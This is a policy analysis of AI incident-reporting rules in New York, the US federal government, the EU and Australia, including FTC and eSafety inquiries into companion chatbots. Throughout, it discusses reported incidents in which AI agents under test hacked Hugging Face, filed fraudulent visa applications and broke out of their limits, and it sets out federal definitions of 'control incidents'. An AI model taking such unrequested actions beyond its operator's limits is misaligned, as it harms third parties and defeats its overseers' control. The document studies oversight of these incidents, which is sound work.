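New York's most useful addition may be a register. Large frontier developers must sign up by 1 January 2027 through a state portal that opened on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a developer counts as large if its revenue was above $500 million in the previous year, the same threshold as in California. The register will show the state which large companies must report incidents to it, so it can see which of them have never sent a report. New York's incident reports are also exempt from its public records law, so the public won't be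 able to check this.

### Federal policy from 2024 to September 2026

The federal government briefly had its own mandatory reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training models with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the weights, and what their tests for dangerous abilities had found. The White House announced in January 2024 that the requirement was in effect, and in September the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

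President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never completed the rule. The order covered training and testing and imposed no general duty to report incidents after release. Officials might have learned from the required reports that OpenAI's models were good at hacking, but they would not necessarily have learned that the models had hacked someone.

By September 2026, Merken and Scarcella could find no broad American law that required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour before it caused concrete harm. More general laws cover some incidents. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information.

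These laws have large gaps for AI incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies that summer, and an incident that alarms safety researchers may not be material to investors in a company as large as Google. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks also did not expose personal data.

The Trump administration preferred voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing the most advanced models, and in early August the White House presented it to a group of leading companies. Nolan reports that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

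The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that attendees couldn't scan or photograph it, so industry has been working largely from memory. The final version contained no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, although the White House presented it less than three weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

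Secrecy makes selection bias harder to measure. Outsiders don't know how the framework defines a covered model, so they can't identify the companies that should be taking part but aren't. The framework appears not to cover models with published weights. Nolan notes that this would exclude the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials.

In late September, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a further agreement with the White House, known as the accord on super intelligence. They committed to several layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

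### The October announcement

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. They called the process "not optional" and a national security obligation. Anthropic had just told the government about the visa applications and other incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the move as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

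The announcement had little visible legal basis, although it sounded like a standing reporting duty. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement, which refers to a memorandum of understanding with leading developers but cites no statute or regulation and specifies no penalty for failing to report. The requirement supposedly applies to all AI companies, but a memorandum can at most commit the companies that signed it.

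Disclosure is therefore still voluntary, whatever the government calls it, but companies are under real pressure to cooperate. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead consumers about safety. A company that depends on good relations with the federal government may find it hard to refuse, much as OpenAI did when Canadian officials warned it of regulation.

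Anthropic had reported the incident itself, and the task force responded with a public statement about "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. None of the visa applications went through, and the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems. The police and the State Department had good reason to want earlier notice. But a competitor with a similar incident that nobody else had noticed might have concluded that it was safer not to report it.

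The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, took on the job of designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

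A day later, three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The guidance is voluntary, but it defines incidents much more broadly than California does. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the guidance doesn't treat the agent as the primary cause. The guidance separately defines near-misses as events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

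The table applies three definitions to two of the incidents.

| Definition | Legal force | Hugging Face hack | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's critical safety incident | Binding | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's proposed addition to SB 53 | Proposal only | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Federal control incident | Voluntary | Covered | Probably covered |

In October 2026, therefore, no company had to follow the American definition that best fitted these incidents. The guidance also asks companies to go well beyond a short description by preserving evidence, keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstructing what the agents did and analysing the root cause.

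Hoefer points out that such reports are valuable to people who want to sue or prosecute. A frank account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could become the main exhibit in a lawsuit, so companies have a reason to write less or to let lawyers remove the most useful parts.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reports that in mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of critical incidents. Officials reportedly worried that the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. If this is right, the administration moved from threats to incentives in about five weeks.

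That would be a partial safe harbour, because advice to federal agencies does not stop a private lawsuit or bind a state attorney general, and agencies may apply it differently. A company deciding whether to report would also wonder what happens after the 12 months. The European Commission, which has been asking about some of the same incidents under EU law, is not party to the arrangement.

Federal action could still change what the states require. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws also let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal requirements.

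California's SB 53 could make voluntary federal guidance binding. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the guidance instead of the state's reporting rules, and it breaks California law if it fails to do so. Because this is optional, a company that expects many control incidents would have a strong reason to keep the narrower state definition, so the broader reports would probably come from companies that expect few.

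## The European Union's code of practice and its power to demand information

The European Union's AI Act combines a voluntary document with a binding duty, as does California's option of following federal guidance. Developers can choose whether to sign a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must still comply, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand information from developers whether or not they have signed.

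### What developers have to report

The rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 sets extra duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as examples of such risks.

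Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and protect the models against theft. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and the definition sets no minimum amount of damage, so this threshold is much lower than the one for catastrophic risks in California's SB 53.

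The Act doesn't define undue delay for these models, but the code's Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for a first report. The table compares them with the deadlines in Article 73, which covers a different group of AI systems.

| Event | Code of practice | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
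| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports should cover the chain of events, the root cause, the response and any related near-misses the developer has found. California doesn't ask for the cause or the response on its form.

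As in the American rules, the deadlines run from when the developer learns its model was involved, but the code also commits signatories to monitoring their models after release. It suggests collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults, watching public forums for signs of misuse and analysing logs while protecting privacy. This commitment is close to the remedy Polinsky and Shavell discuss, in which companies must investigate as well as disclose. It can't remove detection bias, because signatories have a lot of freedom in how hard they look, but it gives the AI Office grounds to question a company that never finds anything.

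High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on these systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These duties would produce some of the most useful post-deployment information under the Act, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. National governments aren't ready either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance.

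### How the Commission demands information

Article 91 gives the Commission the power to compel developers to provide information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission then sends the request, either on its own initiative or because a scientific panel of independent experts has given good reasons for one.

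A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a wrong answer. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one for each request. The company or its representative must supply the information. The company's lawyers can answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Companies outside the EU, including American and Chinese developers, must appoint a representative there, so they can't avoid requests by having no European office.

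Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving a misleading answer is "finable on its own". The Commission wouldn't have to prove that the company's model was dangerous or that it had broken any other rule.

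Companies can't cite trade secrets as a general reason to refuse a request for information. Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone else who applies the Act to protect confidential business information, including trade secrets and source code. This limits what officials can publish or pass on. A developer can therefore give the Commission figures that it wouldn't want competitors to see, but the public may learn very little from them.

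A more serious limit for a government that wants statistics is that, apart from requests that support the scientific panel's work, the Commission can ask only for documents that the Act requires or information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask how a developer monitors misuse, and probably how much misuse the developer has found. It would be harder to justify asking for the number of users in each industry only so that economists could study the spread of AI.

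Officials may also fail to notice that an answer is incomplete, as Coglianese and colleagues warned. The AI Office has opened three channels that could help it check answers without relying on the developer's cooperation. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach within the Office's remit, companies that build products on a model can report that its developer hasn't met its obligations, and people who work with AI companies can report problems confidentially.

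### Who signed the code

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is relevant to serious incidents, and it is meant for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory.

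| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, IBM, Cohere, Writer, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Major developers not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Euronews (2026) described Meta as the notable exception among the leading Western labs. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond what the Act requires. When xAI announced it would sign the safety chapter, it called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

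No Chinese developer has signed the code of practice. Chinese developers also haven't signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has roughly 190 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. People sometimes confuse the two codes, but Meta's signature on the labelling code doesn't commit it to anything on serious incidents.

The companies that signed the code's safety chapter are a different group from those that answer purely voluntary questionnaires. Mistral and xAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey or file a report under the G7's Hiroshima framework, but both signed the chapter. Meta answered the survey but refused to sign the code. Among the nine companies in the institute's AI Safety Index, the five that signed the chapter have an average score of 1.59 out of 4, compared with 0.89 for the four that didn't. This gap of 0.70 is roughly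 half the gap between companies that did and didn't answer the survey (1.25), or between those that did and didn't file a Hiroshima report (1.57).

Nine companies are too few to prove much, but the smaller gap fits with some reluctant companies signing because of the law behind the code. Signing has a practical benefit for a developer that has to comply with the Act anyway.

### Rewards for signing and pressure on those who don't

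The European Commission offered companies that signed the code an easier way to prove compliance. Its invitation to sign promised them more predictability and less paperwork, because the Commission would focus on whether they followed the code. Its *General FAQ* adds that signatories would benefit from "increased trust", and that the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out all their commitments. A company can withdraw its signature at any time.

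According to the same FAQ, non-signatories have to report what they have done to comply and explain why it is enough, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the code. They "may also be subject to a larger number of requests for information" and to more requests for access to their models. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how these companies comply.

This puts a price on staying out. Its effect on selection bias is easy to calculate in the earlier example, where firms' quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs 0.2. Let signing stand for disclosure, and suppose that firms that stay silent now pay a penalty of 0.05 in extra paperwork. A firm at the threshold t gets the same payoff either way:

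t − 0.2 = t/2 − 0.05, so t = 0.3.

Firms above 0.3 now disclose and average 0.65, so the overestimate falls from 0.2 to 0.15. In general, the overestimate equals the cost of disclosure minus the penalty for silence, so it disappears only if the penalty is at least as large as the cost. If the penalty is smaller, the worst firms still accept it and stay silent.

The threat of more requests makes refusing to sign the code more burdensome, but the threat alone would not correct the selection bias, because a company as large as Meta can easily handle some extra legal work. Actual requests under Article 91 could supply the missing information. If the Commission asked non-signatories the questions that signatories have already answered, and the non-signatories answered truthfully, this would correct the bias for those questions. However, the FAQ says only that non-signatories "may" receive more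 requests.

The arrangement could also lead the Commission to ask signatories too few questions, even though a company that signs the code can still choose which facts to emphasise in its reports. Signatories' answers may be hard to compare with Meta's, because signatories follow the code's deadlines and report formats, while Meta can argue for its own interpretation of "without undue delay".

### The first requests

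The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after companies' duties took effect. During that year it depended on their cooperation, with mixed results. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to grant access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if necessary, once its powers began. Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that access came three months later. The prospect of compulsion may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove it.

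The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, had found supervision very cooperative until then. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and the AI Office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

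Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the contents two days later, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had received safety requests, but she didn't name the developers. The Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with safety recommendations from outside. It also asked how they monitored their models' use after release.

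That last topic is post-deployment information, but a company could answer by describing its procedures without giving figures, as it could under the Hiroshima framework. The Commission has not published the requests or the answers, so it isn't clear whether any developer had to supply numbers.

Virkkunen said the safety requests didn't go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cooperative companies therefore avoided a formal request, at least at first. This saves time and may be a sensible reward for cooperation, but it means the Commission has informal answers from some companies and formal ones from others. It can fine a company for a misleading answer only if the company was responding to a formal request.

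The Commission was more systematic about copyright. It wrote to more than 30 companies, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reported that the safety requests also went to about 30 companies, but Virkkunen's account gives that figure only for copyright.

Following up in this way reduces selection bias. The Commission can fine a company that still doesn't respond, though Euractiv reports that it would first send another request. This two-stage procedure probably explains the word "simple" in the title, since under EU competition law a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring it.

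The AI Office has few people to read the answers or test the models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission may also worry about the American response to any fines. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

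### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July, two days before the new powers began, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's AI agent hacks, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. If so, the European rules led OpenAI to report an incident that California's law didn't cover.

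The EU may have heard about the hack before it received the report. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI sent its notice after the public announcement, or if the Commission didn't tell Parliament about the notice. OpenAI may also have sent the notice as a precaution, without accepting that the Act required it.

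*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests to find out how the companies contained and tested their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

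This sequence supports the argument for having both voluntary and mandatory channels. The voluntary documents arrived sooner and presumably helped officials decide what to ask next. But without the power to compel answers, the AI Office would have had to accept whatever the companies chose to include, as METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's limits on their inquiry.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Even a December opening would come about five months after Hugging Face announced the breach, whereas the voluntary inquiry at OpenAI published its findings in about six weeks.

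### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The main legal objection is that both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. As Huxiu sets out the argument, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is a company that puts a model on the market, defined as making it available in the EU for the first time. If the duties in Article 55 begin only at that point, a developer doesn't have to report anything under the Act when its unreleased model breaks into another company's systems.

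Lawyers seem to have made this argument more openly than the companies. OpenAI has publicly stressed cooperation. Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for the region, told Euronews in August that the company had worked closely with the Commission on the Act and the code.

People familiar with the Commission's plans answered this objection by telling Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies during development, because a company can't manage a model's risks responsibly if it waits until release day to start. The Commission's FAQ supports this reading by referring to evaluating models "throughout the entire model lifecycle", but an FAQ can't override the definitions in the Act.

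The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an agent that escapes from a simulation doesn't obviously fit that definition. The objection would be much weaker for any model already on sale when the test took place.

Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Soares had reported in September that legal experts were less sure (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Uuk noted in late November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

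The Commission has a reasonable case, but the wording of the definitions favours the companies enough that a court could decide either way. If the companies won, the EU could still compel reports about the models that people use. But it would have to rely on developers to volunteer information about accidents during development, and a company that was the first to discover an accident could keep it quiet.

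## Compulsory orders to named companies about chatbots

American and Australian regulators can choose companies and order them to answer questions, as the European Commission can with its Article 91 requests. Both have used this power to investigate companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent orders to seven companies. A month later Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent notices to four companies, one of which had also received an FTC order.

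A company can't lawfully ignore a compulsory order, which removes the selection bias that comes from refusals. But the regulator chooses which companies receive orders, and that choice can also produce an unrepresentative sample.

### What the FTC asked

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC sent its chatbot orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the orders covered six corporate groups. Of these, Alphabet, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published breakdowns of how people use their chatbots.

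The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer 23 sets of questions, mostly covering the period since January 2022. Its definition of a companion product is broad enough to include general chatbots that offer emotional support or advice.

| Topic | What companies had to supply |
|---|---|
| Usage | Monthly numbers of users in each age group, and how long they spend chatting |
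| Minors | How the company checks ages, and how often its chatbot produces sexual content for each age group |
| Testing before release | The safety measures it considered, and why it rejected any |
| Monitoring after release | How it looks for harm, and the date, age group and response for each output it linked to harm |
| Complaints | Monthly counts by topic and age group, and the complaints themselves with identifying details removed |
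| Research and warnings | Research on harm or on what keeps people chatting, and documents about concerns that staff had raised |

The FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of time spent chatting. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 teenage users spend ten minutes a day on it and the other ten spend five hours. The median and the 75th percentile are both ten minutes, and the average is 39. Only the 95th percentile, at 300 minutes, shows the heavy use that would worry a child safety regulator.

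When a company publishes no research on harm, outsiders can't tell whether it has done any, but the order requires it to tell the FTC. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who had pushed for the inquiry, cited reports that employees might have warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users. Companies rarely volunteer such warnings.

The FTC also tried to prevent evasive answers. A company official must swear to the report, and the company must explain any incomplete answer. If somebody else holds the missing information, the company has 14 days to say who. This requirement is useful because the developer, the host and the application company may each hold part of the data.

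Companies still have some control over what the FTC learns. Many of the questions ask for documents "sufficient to show" a practice, which lets the company choose which documents to submit. Companies can also negotiate with FTC staff to narrow a question. They only have to supply information they already hold or control, so a company that has never studied harm to teenagers doesn't have to begin doing so. Detection bias also remains, because a company can list only the harmful outputs it has noticed.

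### Why the FTC asked so few companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act makes it slow to question a large sample of companies. Before a federal agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or organisations within 12 months, it generally needs clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The agency must first publish its plan and take comments for 60 days. It then submits the plan to the budget office, which allows another 30 days for comments and has up to 60 days to decide. These steps take three to four months, not counting the time needed to draft the questions and respond to comments. If an agency skips clearance, it can't penalise anyone for not answering.

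The Act covers voluntary surveys as well as compulsory ones, so an agency can't avoid the delay by making its questions optional. Asking fewer than ten companies doesn't always avoid it either, because the budget office's regulations presume that a request to all or a substantial majority of an industry involves ten or more respondents, even if the industry is smaller. An agency that sent the same questions to every leading AI developer could therefore need clearance, even though there are only a handful.

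Agencies don't need clearance for an investigation or legal action against specific companies, or for certain antitrust demands. The exception for investigations doesn't cover general studies of an industry, such as the chatbot inquiry. In an emergency, the budget office can quickly grant an approval that lasts up to 180 days. Independent commissions, including the FTC, can override a refusal by majority vote.

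The FTC's recent studies of technology companies have all stayed below ten recipients.

| Study | Recipients | Orders sent | Findings published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video streaming | 9 | December 2020 | September 2024 |
| AI partnerships | 5 | January 2024 | January 2025 |
| Pricing based on personal data | 8 | July 2024 | January 2025 (initial findings) |
| Companion chatbots | 7 | September 2025 | Expected in 2027 |

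The FTC's AI partnerships study looked at deals between large cloud companies and AI developers, and staff published their report after about a year (FTC 2025). An earlier study, of companies that buy patents in order to demand payment from alleged infringers, took longer. The FTC announced its plan to question about 25 of these companies in September 2013 and got clearance in August 2014, so clearance alone took nearly as long as the whole AI partnerships study. The patent report came out in October 2016.

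The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that the agency had picked the chatbot companies "very selectively" to keep the study short. He worried about publishing a report on an industry that had changed completely since the study began. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which he didn't mention, probably made a much larger sample unattractive, but it doesn't explain why the FTC stopped at seven companies, because adding two more wouldn't have reached the Act's threshold.

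Orders sent to a few large companies can cover most users and still miss many incidents. Suppose seven large companies have 95% of all users and 3 serious incidents per million users, while small companion apps have the other 5% of users and 20 incidents per million. The overall rate is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.85 incidents per million users. The small apps account for 1 of those 3.85, so a regulator that questioned only the large companies would miss about 26% of serious incidents.

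A regulator can also introduce the opposite error by choosing companies because of alarming news stories, since the average across those companies would make the industry look worse than it is. Whichever way the list is biased, outsiders can see which companies are on it, and the regulator can add others later.

### What has come out of the FTC study

The FTC had published no findings by June 2026. Ferguson told MLex that companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. The agency had issued the orders nine months earlier with a 45-day deadline, so at least some of the material probably came late. Ferguson expected to publish a report in 2027, which would be quick, since he said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), staff have to obtain and review the answers, write a report and get the commissioners' approval to release it.

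Ferguson hopes the report will help legislators who now depend on anecdotes and prominent cases. But MLex counted more than 35 states that had already introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven that had passed specific rules on how chatbots interact with minors. The report may still help states amend their laws, but it will arrive too late for the first round of drafting.

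The FTC is also using compulsory powers for law enforcement. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the agency opened an investigation in summer 2026 into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, and confirmed it on 30 September. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

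Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents. The FTC is sensible to follow up on disclosed incidents, since it can hardly investigate ones it hasn't heard about. To avoid discouraging disclosure, a regulator could send the same demand to some competitors that have disclosed nothing.

### Australia's notices

Australia has produced public results much faster. Its Online Safety Act lets the eSafety Commissioner require companies to report, either once or at regular intervals, on how they meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent one-off notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which runs the Nomi app. eSafety published the results in March 2026, about five months later.

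eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) names each company alongside its answers. The reports of harmful content in the table are worldwide figures for July to September 2025, and include only those that the company confirmed as breaches of its own rules.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
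| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of child sexual abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | No specific rule | 2 |
| Reports about pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No rule | 0 |

None of the four had robust age checks. According to eSafety's main findings, only Character.AI directed users to help when their messages mentioned self-harm. Chub AI used no tools to check its models' output and relied on choosing models it thought were less likely to generate adult content. When Australian users searched for some characters, Chub AI told them that the law restricted the content and suggested using a VPN, software that can hide a user's location.

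The companies would have had little reason to publish these unflattering facts. The facts also support the concern about small apps in the FTC's sample, because the two companies with no dedicated safety staff had the fewest young users in Australia. Nomi had only seven employees, so it may have been too small for a safety team.

The counts of harmful content are much less useful for comparing the companies. Character.AI had five times Chai's share of Australian children but about 190 times as many confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material. The comparison is rough because the reports come from users of all ages around the world, but a gap this large probably also reflects how easily users could report problems and how carefully the companies checked. Chai upgraded its user reporting system after receiving the notice. Chub AI had no count of pornography breaches because its rules didn't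 mention pornography.

eSafety also asked for the error rate of each tool that the companies used to detect harmful content. With those rates it might have estimated how much each company was missing. Chub AI didn't have them, and Nomi didn't know some and no longer recorded others. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI replied that its methods didn't translate into a single error rate. A regulator can't compel a company to hand over a figure that doesn't exist, though it can publish the fact that the company never measured it.

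eSafety didn't test the apps to verify the answers. The lack of testing matters for Chai, which stated that it used a special model to provide "resources and de-escalation" when a user intended self-harm. eSafety nevertheless listed Chai among the companies that didn't direct such users to help. Even a few test conversations might have shown what users actually saw.

Like the FTC, eSafety chose a small part of the market. It warned that its choice didn't reflect particular concern about these four and that other services might be doing better or worse. Its survey of 1,950 children found that 79% had used an AI companion or a general assistant, but only 8% had used a companion. More than half of the children who had used either had done so for purposes such as discussing their feelings or getting health advice. Questioning four companion apps therefore reveals little about most of the emotional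 conversations Australian children have with chatbots.

### Changes after the notices

The companies also changed their products. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, and Nomi promised better age checks.

The notices may have contributed, but companies were also under pressure from new Australian codes on age-restricted material, which took full effect on 9 March 2026 with penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. A company that expected to have to check users' ages from March had good reason to start earlier.

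According to eSafety, Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety sent the notices. eSafety described the withdrawal as a positive development following the notices, but earlier contact with the regulator may have prompted it. Chub AI still answered its notice. A small company with few Australian customers can avoid future obligations by leaving, and users with a VPN may still be able to reach it.

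### Companies that did not comply

eSafety has reported no penalties against the four chatbot companies for how they answered. It has penalised two other technology companies over similar notices.

In February 2023 eSafety asked Twitter, now X, how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. eSafety alleged that the company had left some questions unanswered and had not answered others truthfully and accurately. That September it issued a penalty of A$610,500, which X didn't pay. Cosoleto reports in *X Corp fined $650k for failing to respond to eSafety Commissioner notice* that X eventually admitted it had failed to comply, and that the Federal Court fined it A$650,000 more than three years after the notice. This was only about 6% more than the original penalty, so apart from legal costs, the delay cost X little. By then X had changed its name and many of its policies, and the missing answers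 would have described the company before those changes.

The messaging service Telegram was more than five months late in answering a March 2024 notice on terrorist and child abuse material. eSafety's *Australia takes enforcement action against Telegram for serious delay* announced a penalty of almost A$1 million. Neilson (2025) reported in *Telegram ditches challenge of $1m penalty for extremist material notice* that Telegram challenged the notice in court but dropped the case in November 2025.

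Fines of this size are unlikely to frighten a large AI developer. The main American penalty, for failing to file a 6(b) report, is even smaller at a few hundred dollars a day, although the government can also ask a court to order compliance. An Australian bill from June 2026, connected with the country's ban on social media for under-16s, would double the maximum fine under the online safety law to A$99 million. It would also let eSafety compel companies to hand over board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Documents written before a regulator asks questions are harder to tailor than a report written for it.

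### Promises to the UK's Information Commissioner

In 2026 ten AI developers promised changes after the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, questioned them. An American agency would normally have needed clearance before putting the same questions to ten companies.

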